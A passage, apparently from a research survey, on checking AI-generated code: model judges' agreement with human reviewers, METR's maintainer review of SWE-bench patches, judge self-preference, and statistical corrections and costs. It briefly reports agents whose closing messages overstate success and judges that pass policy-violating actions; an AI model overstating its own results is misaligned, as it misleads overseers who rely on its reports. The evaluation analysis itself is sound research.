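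On yes-or-no questions about rule violations, this judge matched the majority of human annotators in 85.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.710. Lu and colleagues do not report the number of submissions or annotators, so the uncertainty is unknown. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.49. Chance agreement falls below one half only if the judge gave one verdict more than half the time and the annotators gave it less than half the time. Because they disagreed in only 14.8% of cases, a value this low is possible only if nearly all the disagreements went the same way. The judge was therefore consistently stricter or consistently more lenient than the annotators, but these figures do not show which.

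For Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues had four models operate the browser agent on 18 apps. They compared the verdicts with those of human reviewers on 1,401 steps.

| Model operating the browser agent | Average agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

The best three models came close to, but did not reach, the 88.6% to 93.6% agreement between human reviewers. Tran and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the benchmark.

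These percentages describe steps, but the benchmark's scores depend on whole workflows. If an agent judges ten workflows of ten steps each and gets 14 of the 100 steps wrong, the errors could change at most two workflow results if they all fall in two workflows, but as many as ten if they are spread across all of them. Errors are likely to cluster because later steps often depend on earlier ones, such as logging in. Measuring agreement on whole workflows would check the published scores more directly.

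On single functions, where a judge has much less to read, model judges' advantage over simple text comparison varies with the task. Wang and colleagues compared model judges with human scores for 150 responses per task. For translating code between programming languages, the best judge's correlation with the human scores was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for ChrF++, which measures overlapping character sequences. For writing code from a description, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.65.

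### The GPT-5.2 result

An agreement of 36.1% is strange, because choosing at random would match people's judgments about half the time. Tran and colleagues do not explain the low figure, but their paper contains some clues.

The benchmark marks a workflow as failed if the agent's run ends without a verdict in the expected format, for example because it ran out of time. If most of GPT-5.2's runs ended this way, nearly every step would be marked as failed, and GPT-5.2 would agree with the human reviewers only on the steps they also failed. Its 36.1% agreement with them would then mean that they passed about 64% of the steps, which is plausible for these apps. GPT-5.2's agreement with the other three models was similarly low, at 33.1% to 38.8%.

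The difference in cost is also consistent with many GPT-5.2 runs stopping early. GPT-5.2 cost $0.093 per workflow and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.48, about 16 times as much, though different prices per word could account for part of the gap. A general inability to use a browser is a less likely explanation, since GPT-5.2 averaged 26.4 browser calls per app when building apps for the same benchmark, and its apps were among the best.

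GPT-5.2 may still have completed its runs and simply been far too strict. Counting the runs that returned no verdict, and recalculating agreement without them, would settle the question. Until someone does so, the 36.1% figure is poor evidence about GPT-5.2's judgement. It still gives good reason to think that changing the model can ruin an evaluation that otherwise works, and that the failure may make the software look poor.

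### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

Model judges often give stable verdicts. Tran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluate the same 18 apps five times, and the standard errors of its average scores were 1 to 3 percentage points. Most of the variation in the benchmark came from the tested models building a different app each time.

But stable verdicts are not necessarily correct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured stability and correctness separately on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. An agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or shop and can change a database, for example by cancelling a booking. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. Im also had GPT-4.1 mini judge from each conversation, including the agent's actions, whether the agent had succeeded.

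The judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of 2,160 conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passed | 1,136 | 17 |
| Benchmark failed | 929 | 78 |

The judge passed almost every conversation, which explains both percentages. Two unrelated judges that each passed about 95% of conversations would agree with each other about 90% of the time by chance. A judge that always passed the agent would have agreed with the benchmark on 53.4% of conversations, and kappa for the real judge is only about 0.07.

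To check whether the benchmark's own scoring was at fault, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand without seeing any automated verdict. Weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, their labels for whether the agent had handled the task correctly matched the benchmark's scoring in 81.8% of cases and the judge's verdicts in 58.4%. Nearly all the judge's errors were false acceptances. The judge passed all 11 of the labelled conversations in which the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify.

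Providing the policy document and using a stronger model did not reliably solve this. The document made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 mini. Without it, the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. A simple rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred also caught all 11, and it failed only 2 of the 55.

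Software evaluations may have quite different error rates, but the failure Im describes could easily occur there, because a coding agent also leaves a record that may make the result sound better than it is. A judge that reads a confident closing message needs to check it against the program. The three concurring runs in E2EDevBench protect only against unstable verdicts, since a judge that misreads a requirement will probably misread it in all three runs.

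The position bias described earlier for general text tasks also affects model judges of code. Wang and colleagues found that judges often changed their verdict when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.

### Judges and their own model family

A judge may favour work by models from its own family. Im lists self-preference among the documented biases of language models used as judges. If it extends to generated software, it could distort model comparisons even when the judge agrees well with people overall.

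The risk of bias depends on which models built the programs. In E2EDevBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged systems that all ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. A preference for the whole Gemini family would raise every score, while a preference for its own output would favour the Pro systems over the Flash ones. In Vibe Code Bench, a Claude model scores apps built by Claude models and their competitors. GPT-5.3-Codex came first there with 61.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%, so any bias towards Claude did not put a Claude model first, though it could have narrowed the gap.

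The human ratings in Tran and colleagues' study could help test for self-preference, because the 18 apps came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published agreement figures combine all three, so one would have to calculate, for each builder, how much more often the judge passed a step than people did. Suppose a Claude judge passed 5 percentage points more steps than people did on Claude's apps, but only 1 point more on the others. The extra 4 points could not come from Claude's apps being better, since people rated the same apps. They might still come from a feature that Claude's apps share, such as a layout that is easier for any browser agent to operate. If judges from other families showed the same 4-point difference, that explanation would be more likely than self-preference.

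### Checks before using a judge's scores

These checks follow from the problems above. A team should run them on programs that it did not use to develop the judge's instructions.

1. Have at least two people independently judge a sample of the programs, using the same requirements as the judge. Publish the four counts of "met" and "not met" verdicts from the judge and the people, not only a percentage.
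2. Calculate how well a judge would do if it always answered "met" or always answered "not met". If the real judge is only a few points better, its verdicts are of little use.
3. Calculate false acceptance and false rejection rates separately for each framework or model. If they differ much, do not rely on the ranking.
4. Check agreement at the level of the published score. If the score counts whole workflows, agreement on single steps is not enough.
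5. Take a program that people accepted and disable one feature. The judge should reject the affected requirement and leave unrelated verdicts unchanged. Then give it an unfinished program with a closing message that claims success.
6. Count runs that end without a verdict separately from failures, and investigate if there are more than a few.
7. Run the judge several times on the same programs. If it compares pairs, show each pair in both orders.
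8. If the judge shares a model family with any of the developers, compare its errors on that family's programs with its errors on the rest, and have a judge from another family score the same sample.
9. Repeat the checks after any change to the model, the instructions or the evidence. In Im's study, adding one document turned a judge that missed many faults into one that rejected most of the correct work.

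## Checking test results against expert acceptance

Maintainers send back many patches that pass every test. In March 2026, METR published the most direct comparison so far between test results and maintainers' decisions, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified and people who maintain the software those tasks come from.

### The design of METR's study

METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 model-written patches. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one on pytest (which runs tests). The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

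METR imitated ordinary code review by uploading the patches to private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of each issue. It also removed leftover debugging files and hid the source of each patch. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and estimated how close it was to being acceptable. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that had failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

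The maintainers saw the same issue several times with different models' patches, which could have made them stricter or more lenient. METR spread these repeats over separate rounds and found no sign that the acceptance rate differed in later rounds.

The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so the study cannot show how often two maintainers would agree. METR instead checked the reviewers against human work known to be good.

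### The human baseline

As mentioned earlier, the maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged (added to their main code). If a model's patches were exactly as good, one would expect maintainers to accept about 68% of those too, so 100% is the wrong standard for comparison. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one. For a model with a rate of 34%, this gives

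$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

The adjustment leaves test scores unchanged, because all the human-written patches pass the tests.

On average, the acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score after the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points below it before (standard error 2.2). Together, these gaps reveal the approximate averages behind them. If $t$ is the percentage of attempts that passed the tests and $m$ is the percentage that maintainers accepted, then

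$$t - m = 34.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad t - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2$$

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests. METR says in its summary that they would reject roughly half of such patches. By these averages, the rejection rate is about 61% before the adjustment and 42% after it.

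The human baseline is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches, and METR's standard errors do not include this uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that interval and about 29 at the high end, which is substantial in either case.

Dividing by the baseline also assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject good human work affected the models' patches in the same proportion. But some maintainers may have recognised a human-written patch from their own project, which would raise the baseline and lower the models' adjusted scores.

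The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The study included only one pytest maintainer, so we can't tell whether the project or that maintainer is unusually demanding.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that had been the best available at release. For scikit-learn alone, the trend was in the opposite direction.

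### Requirements and unwritten standards

METR's three main reasons for rejection concern different kinds of fault:

- **Core functionality:** The patch has bugs or does not solve the issue. It fails a stated requirement, and the tests missed the failure.
- **Breaking other code:** The patch damages another part of the project. Few issues mention this, but any competent developer would infer that the rest of the software must keep working, so the patch fails an implied requirement.
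- **Code quality:** The code is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. Such a patch may do everything the issue asks.

Only the first two are false acceptances in the sense used so far. Better tests could catch them, but a test of behaviour cannot detect a badly organised function. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as calling functional errors "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

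The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models, which matters when ranking them by tests. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely improved, but many more of the rejected solutions passed the tests and had only quality problems. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models. METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 came second of the five by tests, at 39 minutes, and joint last by maintainers' verdicts, at 2 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on both measures, at 50 and 8 minutes. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

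"Unwritten" here means not stated in the issue. Some of these standards may be recorded elsewhere, in a project's style guide or automatic formatter, but maintainers also apply standards that nobody has written down. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research showing that maintainers consider design and architecture, as well as the contributor's reputation and responsiveness. Reputation doesn't affect whether the software works, which is one reason to hide the source of a patch.

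Maintainers can write some of these standards down. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition in which maintainers divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and non-blockers. In one task, the agent must create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same message either way, but the maintainer made this a blocker because the message would split in two if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text. A strict reader could call this a stated requirement, since the task said to use the function for every warning, so the boundary between a requirement and a standard is not always clear even when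 both are written down.

### METR's smaller study from 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with code review on 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, each for a different task. Four of the patches had passed the tests, but the staff judged none of the 15 ready to merge.

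| Fault | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

One patch that passed added a function for cutting text without splitting emoji and similar characters. It behaved just like the human version, but it duplicated the work of an existing library function and included unnecessary checks. METR estimated that fixing these problems and adding the missing tests and documentation would take 15 minutes. The average estimate for the four patches that passed was 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers spent on average on the tasks.

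Some of these faults involve written instructions. METR told the agent to run the project's linting steps (automatic checks of style and common mistakes), so leftover linting errors mean that it ignored the instruction or failed to carry it out.

The result for the four patches that passed the tests is weak evidence by itself. If reviewers accepted 39% of such patches, as in the 2026 study, they would still reject all four about 14% of the time. The reviewers did not maintain either project, and there was no human baseline to show how strict they were. The tasks were also much larger, with human-written patches that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so there was much more that a patch could omit.

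### Objections to the comparison

METR's study compares models' first drafts with finished human work. The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, and the 47 human-written patches were the final versions that projects merged. METR therefore does not conclude that models are unable to write acceptable code.

Many of the rejected patches may have needed little revision. When METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to acceptable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. About 11 points of the gap seem to come from patches that maintainers rejected but considered nearly ready.

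The reviewers also lacked continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every proposed change. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, but they could not run tests or linters in the review environment. They may have missed faults that the checks would have revealed, or rejected patches over formatting errors that the checks would have prompted the author to fix. The human-written patches were also reviewed without these checks, so comparing against that baseline should correct for some of this effect. METR also departed from normal practice by asking reviewers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

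The issues were years old, and a maintainer today may apply standards that did not exist when the project merged the human patch. This could explain part of the 68%.

METR's maintainers may also have guessed which patches came from models. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about revisions that had already passed automated checks. For revisions that added tests, 79.5% said they would probably accept a human's work without further explanation, but only 61.5% said so of an AI's. The drop was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. If the maintainers shared this attitude and recognised a model's style, the gap between test results and their acceptance decisions is partly a reaction to AI authorship.

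The most serious limitation now is the age of the models, none of which is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold shortfall soon closes. The 24.2 points come from a group of 2025 models and should not be subtracted from a current model's test score.

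### Good patches that fail the tests

METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, which assumes that tests rarely fail a patch a maintainer would accept. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and only one issue (3.7%) had valid patches that the tests had failed. METR did not select these patches at random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

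The audits described earlier found far more overspecified tests. Of the 138 difficult tasks that OpenAI examined, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, and another 18.8% had tests that checked functionality the description did not mention. Aggarwal and Hu's model judges flagged 23% of the whole benchmark.

The audits and METR disagree partly because they count different things. The audits count tasks on which a correct patch could fail the tests, while METR looked for patches that had failed the tests but that a maintainer would still merge. A task with an unfair test may not produce such a patch, because the agent's patch may be wrong anyway, or it may work but not meet the maintainer's other standards.

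As a rough calculation, suppose that a fifth of the failed patches worked correctly and that maintainers accepted 39% of those, the same rate as for patches that passed the tests. Maintainers would then accept about 8% of all failed patches, or two in 27, and the probability of their accepting one or none would be about 37%. If half the failed patches worked, the expected number accepted would be about five, and the probability of one or none would be only about 2%. METR's result is therefore compatible with a moderate number of false rejections, but not easily with most of the failed patches having worked.

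The projects may differ too. The overspecified tests described earlier came from pylint, SymPy and Django, and METR's maintainers reviewed no patches from these projects. A maintainer review of failed patches from the tasks the audits flagged would settle much of the question, but nobody has published one.

False rejections would narrow METR's gap but probably not remove it. If maintainers accepted 3.7% of the failed patches, the adjusted gap would fall from 24.2 points to about 22. If they accepted 19%, it would fall to about 12. The gap would disappear only if they accepted about 39% of failed patches, in which case passing the tests would not help predict acceptance. The finding that maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed does not depend on any assumption about failed patches.

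### Evidence from newer models

No study appears to have repeated METR's design with newer models or let agents revise their patches after a maintainer's comments. The closest substitute is Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, which has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. It reports how often a patch passes all the correctness checks and how often it also passes several quality checks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads, with 61.8% of its patches passing the correctness checks and 39.3% passing both sets. GPT-6 Astra follows with 60% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's correct patches fail the quality checks.

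This resembles METR's gap, but no maintainer reviews the patches. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compare each patch with an expert's solution, using pass marks that Snorkel AI calibrated against human reviewers. The quality scores have also changed a lot. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 56.8% on correctness and 15.9% with quality included (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*). The current leaderboard lists it at 52.6% and 29.5%. The share of its correct patches that also passed on quality therefore doubled from 28% to 56%. The tasks, the model's settings or the scoring may have changed, so neither figure can be treated as a fixed property of the model.

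Experts who answer a narrower question may find fewer faults. In *SecProbe* (2026), 100 patches for security weaknesses passed the tests. An expert saw only those on which two model reviews differed by more than 20 points out of 100, and judged 8 of the 100 incomplete. Incomplete patches among the rest could have been missed.

Acceptance rates in everyday open-source work are higher than METR's. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports rates from 45% for Copilot to 83% for Codex. But people choose which agent-written changes to submit and can revise them first, and some approve their own. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a project owner who submitted an agent's 19-line performance fix and merged it four minutes later without a review. Standards also vary. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026),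 projects merged 73.5% of agents' refactoring changes, many of which introduced new warnings from a code checker. A merge is good evidence of quality only if an independent reviewer has checked the change carefully.

### Running the check on another suite

A team can apply METR's method to its own tests and correct several of the method's weaknesses. It needs a random sample of generated software that passed the tests, a random sample that failed, and some human work it has good reason to trust. Reviewers should see all three in the same format and in mixed order, without being told the test results or whether a human or a model wrote each item, and they should not already know the human work. If the project keeps early versions of human patches, the first version submitted for review is a fairer comparison with a model's first draft than the merged version.

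Reviewers should say whether each item meets the requirements and, separately, whether they would accept it as it stands. The first answer can be used to check the tests, while the second also reflects unwritten standards. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends judging any difference from a reference solution against the stated requirements, because a different result is not necessarily wrong.

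In this invented example, 600 of 1,000 generated patches passed the tests and 400 failed. Reviewers examine a tenth of each group, along with 30 human-written patches.

| Patches | Reviewed | Meet the requirements | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, passed the tests | 60 | 48 | 27 |
| Generated, failed the tests | 40 | 6 | 3 |
| Human-written, known to be good | 30 | 29 | 24 |

The reviewers judged 46 of the generated patches to be wrong, and the tests accepted 12 of these, a false acceptance rate of 26%. The reviewers judged the other 54 to meet the requirements, and the tests rejected 6 of these, a false rejection rate of 11%. The test score of 60% is close to the reviewers' 54% only because the 6 false rejections offset half of the 12 false acceptances.

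The reviewers would accept 30 of the 100 generated patches. Dividing by their 80% acceptance rate for human work gives an adjusted rate of 37.5%. Most of the difference between 54% and 30% comes from standards outside the requirements, and better tests of behaviour would not remove it. Someone should also investigate the one human-written patch that reviewers marked as not meeting the requirements, since either the reviewer or the patch is wrong.

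If experts review only the patches that passed the tests, they will miss the correct patches that the tests rejected, and there can be many of these. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the configuration whose tests caught the most wrong patches (88.57%) accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. If the team reviews different fractions of the passing and failing patches, it needs to weight the results by the size of each group before combining them.

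For whole programs, where no merged human version may exist, a developer can write the known-good version from the specification alone.

Reviewers should have the automated checks they normally use, and at least two of them should judge some of the same items so the team can measure their agreement. To find out how much of the gap between test results and expert acceptance comes from judging first drafts, the team can return the reviewers' comments to the agent, allow one revision, and report acceptance before and after it.

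## Budgeting and combining expert ratings with automated scores

Experts are expensive and automated scorers make mistakes, so many teams use both. They score every output automatically, have experts rate a sample, and use the expert ratings to correct the automated scores. How much money this saves depends on the prices of expert ratings and automated scores, and on how well the automated scores predict expert ratings.

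### Fixed costs and costs per verdict

Automated scoring has an upfront cost because someone has to write and audit the tests, or build a model judge and have people label programs to check it. After that, each score is cheap. Expert rating needs less preparation, but each rating costs about as much as the last.

Let $F$ be the fixed cost of the automated scorer, $a$ the cost of each automated verdict and $h$ the cost of each expert verdict. For $n$ verdicts, automation costs $F + an$ and experts cost $hn$. The two are equal at

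$$n^* = \frac{F}{h-a}$$

and automation is cheaper beyond that point. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 for a human judgment and $0.01 for a model's as typical prices. If a judge cost $2,000 to build and check, it would become cheaper than people at the 401st verdict.

A judge with general instructions can serve a whole benchmark, but each set of hidden tests fits only one task, so the cost of tests per program depends on how many programs attempt that task. The DevAI panel spent about 31 minutes of paid time on each program, including discussion. If writing and auditing the tests for one task took 10 hours at the same wage, the tests would become cheaper than human rating at the 20th program. A benchmark that runs a dozen models several times each would easily reach that number, but a developer checking a single app would not.

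The team also pays some of the fixed cost again whenever it changes the judge or repairs a test, because it has to repeat its checks.

### What the DevAI ratings cost

Zhuge and colleagues report that the human panel spent 58 hours rating individually and 28.5 hours in discussion. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, those 86.5 hours cost $1,297.50. The automated judge with tools cost $30.58 and took 118 minutes. There were 1,095 requirements to judge across the three frameworks, so the cost per requirement was about $1.18 for the panel and $0.03 for the judge.

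Few experts in AI development work for $15 an hour. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* describes a study in which experienced programmers earned $60 an hour for rating code summaries, and a specialist may well charge $100. The table shows the human cost recalculated at these wages, with the cost per requirement in brackets.

| Who rates the 1,095 requirements | $15 an hour | $60 an hour | $100 an hour |
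|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters, then discussion | $1,298 ($1.18) | $5,190 ($4.74) | $8,650 ($7.90) |
| Three raters, majority vote | $870 ($0.79) | $3,480 ($3.18) | $5,800 ($5.30) |
| One rater | $290 ($0.26) | $1,160 ($1.06) | $1,933 ($1.77) |

The judge was roughly as accurate as one rater, so the fairer cost comparison is with one rater, in the bottom row. The judge is 9 times cheaper than one rater at $15 an hour and 63 times cheaper at $100. Compared with the full panel, it is about 42 times cheaper at $15 an hour and 283 times cheaper at $100.

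These figures leave out the work of developing the judge and the human labels that validated it. The labels alone cost as much as the whole panel. If they are the only fixed cost, the break-even point at $15 an hour is

$$n^* = \frac{1297.50}{1.18-0.03} \approx 1{,}120$$

or slightly more verdicts than the study needed. The judge therefore saved nothing the first time, and would start to save money only on the next framework. Suppose an engineer also spent 80 hours building it, and everyone earned $100 an hour. The fixed cost would be $16,650 and the break-even point about 2,100 verdicts, or six frameworks.

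Accuracy and price were almost unrelated in this study. The plain judge matched the panel far less often than the judge with tools, yet at $29.63 it cost only 95 cents less. It finished in 11 minutes but had to read more text for each verdict because it had no modules to select the relevant material. Both judges cost much less than generating the software, since running the three frameworks on all 55 tasks cost about $632.

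### What browser agents cost

A browser agent costs more because it takes many actions to reach a verdict. Scoring one model on Vibe Code Bench means running 473 workflows, and Tran and colleagues give prices for two of the evaluator models they tried.

| Evaluator | Per workflow | Per model tested | For all 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.093 | $44 | $704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1.48 | $700 | $11,201 |

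Tran and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over GPT-5.2, which costs 6% as much, because they put agreement with people ahead of cost. GPT-5.2 was the evaluator that disagreed with people on most steps.

At Claude Sonnet 4.6's price, having the agent check one app costs about $14, more than building one cost with 14 of the 16 models. The agent may not be cheaper than a person. A workflow of about 11 steps costs $1.48, which would buy almost six minutes of a person's work at $15 an hour, or 53 seconds at $100 an hour. Six minutes may be enough to click through the workflow. At low wages, the agent's main advantage is that it can run hundreds of workflows at once and repeat them on demand.

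### Correcting a judge's score

A small set of expert labels can show how often a judge errs in each direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of met requirements that the judge accepts. It equals 1 minus the false rejection rate.
- Specificity is the share of unmet requirements that the judge rejects. It equals 1 minus the false acceptance rate.

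If $\theta$ is the true share of requirements met, the judge accepts some of the met ones correctly and some of the unmet ones by mistake:

$$\text{observed rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

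Suppose a judge marks 60% of requirements as met, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected share is

$$\frac{0.60+0.90-1}{0.80+0.90-1} = \frac{0.50}{0.70} \approx 71\%$$

As a check, if 714 of 1,000 requirements are met, the judge accepts 571 of those and 29 of the 286 unmet ones, or 600 in total.

The same judge scores too high, rather than too low, when fewer than a third of the requirements are met, because its false acceptances then outnumber its false rejections. Uncorrected scores therefore make weak and strong frameworks look more alike than they are. Here, a true difference of 10 points between two frameworks appears as 7.

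The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, measures how well the judge separates met from unmet requirements. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the other numbers. The customer-service judge in Im's study, which passed almost everything, had a $J$ of about 0.06 against the benchmark's own scoring. A one-point error in its observed rate would become a 16-point error in the corrected score, so no realistic number of labels would make the correction useful.

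### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average score without calculating sensitivity or specificity. The judge scores everything, and experts label a random sample. The team then subtracts the judge's average on the sample from the experts' average and adds the difference to the judge's overall average. For example, if the judge passes 60% of all requirements, but on the sample it passes 58% and the experts pass 70%, the corrected pass rate is 72%.

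Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write this as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's overall pass rate, $m$ is the number of expert labels, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the expert's verdicts on item $j$, with 1 for met and 0 for not met.

PPI gives the judge full weight even when it is poor. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' average and adds only a fraction of the information from the judge:

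$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the experts' average rating on the sample and $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ is the judge's average on the same sample. The team chooses $\lambda$ to make the result as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the experts', the best $\lambda$ is zero and the result is the experts' average.

All of this depends on the experts labeling a random sample of the programs. If they label only the programs that were easy to install, the judge's errors on those programs may differ from its errors on the rest.

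### Uncertainty from a small sample

The expert labels limit how precise the correction can be. The next table continues the example, in which 71% of requirements are met and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The judge alone scores 1,000 requirements, and experts label a separate random sample. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, calculated with the variance formulas from Lee and Chen and their colleagues.

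| Method | 100 expert labels | 400 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average, ignoring the judge | ±8.9 points | ±4.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±11.3 points | ±6.8 points |
| PPI | ±8.4 points | ±4.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.0 points | ±3.7 points |

The sensitivity and specificity correction does worse here than ignoring the judge and averaging the expert labels. It removes the bias, but it has to estimate two error rates from a small sample and then divide by 0.70. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples PPI is always more precise than this correction. PPI++ is the best of the four methods in the example, making 100 expert labels as precise as about 161 would be on their own.

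Lee and colleagues derived the conditions under which their correction beats using expert ratings alone, and tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the judges was accurate enough to meet the conditions, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1 mini did meet them on an easier benchmark. The DevAI judge with tools would also have met them on OpenHands, where its sensitivity was about 0.89 and its specificity about 0.91, calculated from the published results.

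These margins assume that every label is independent, but requirements from the same program often succeed or fail together. If experts label $k$ requirements per program and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about

$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

DevAI has between six and seven requirements per task. If labels on the same program had a correlation of 0.3, dividing by a factor of 2.7 would make 100 labels equivalent to about 37 independent ones. Spreading the labels over more programs reduces the problem but costs more, because the rater has to install and understand each new program.

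### How many ratings a judge can replace

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, asks how many expert ratings a team needs for a given precision. That number depends on $R^2$, the share of the variation in experts' ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If a team would need 200 expert ratings without a judge, then with an $R^2$ of 0.70 it needs only 65 when it has 2,000 judge ratings, and just under 100 when it has 400.

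More judge ratings help less and less. However many the team collects, it still needs at least

$$200 \times (1-R^2) = 60$$

expert ratings. For the DevAI judge with tools and trajectories, $R^2$ was roughly 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the framework. A team using it in place of most of those 200 ratings would still need somewhere between 70 and 95. That is a useful saving, but much smaller than the price difference between $7.90 and $0.03 suggests.

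A more general limit applies when a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no correction can then reduce the number of human labels by more than half. This limit did not apply to DevAI, where the frameworks met fewer than half of their requirements and the judge was right about nine times out of ten. It could easily apply to the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, where every system solved at least 87% of the tasks and many would be more accurate than a judge with 90% accuracy.

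The best number of ratings also depends on their price. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of items that should go to the more expensive rater:

$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{h}\times\frac{E}{V-E}}$$

As before, $a$ and $h$ are the prices of an automated verdict and a human one. For yes-or-no verdicts, $E$ is the share on which the judge and the expert differ, and $V$ is $\theta(1-\theta)$, the variance of the expert's verdicts. On GPT-Pilot, the DevAI judge differed from the panel on 13.4% of requirements, and $V$ was 0.247. Under the formula, the panel rates 17% of the items if expert time is priced at $15 an hour and 6.5% at $100. For the plain judge without trajectories, $E$ was 34.7%, which is larger than $V$, so people rate every item.

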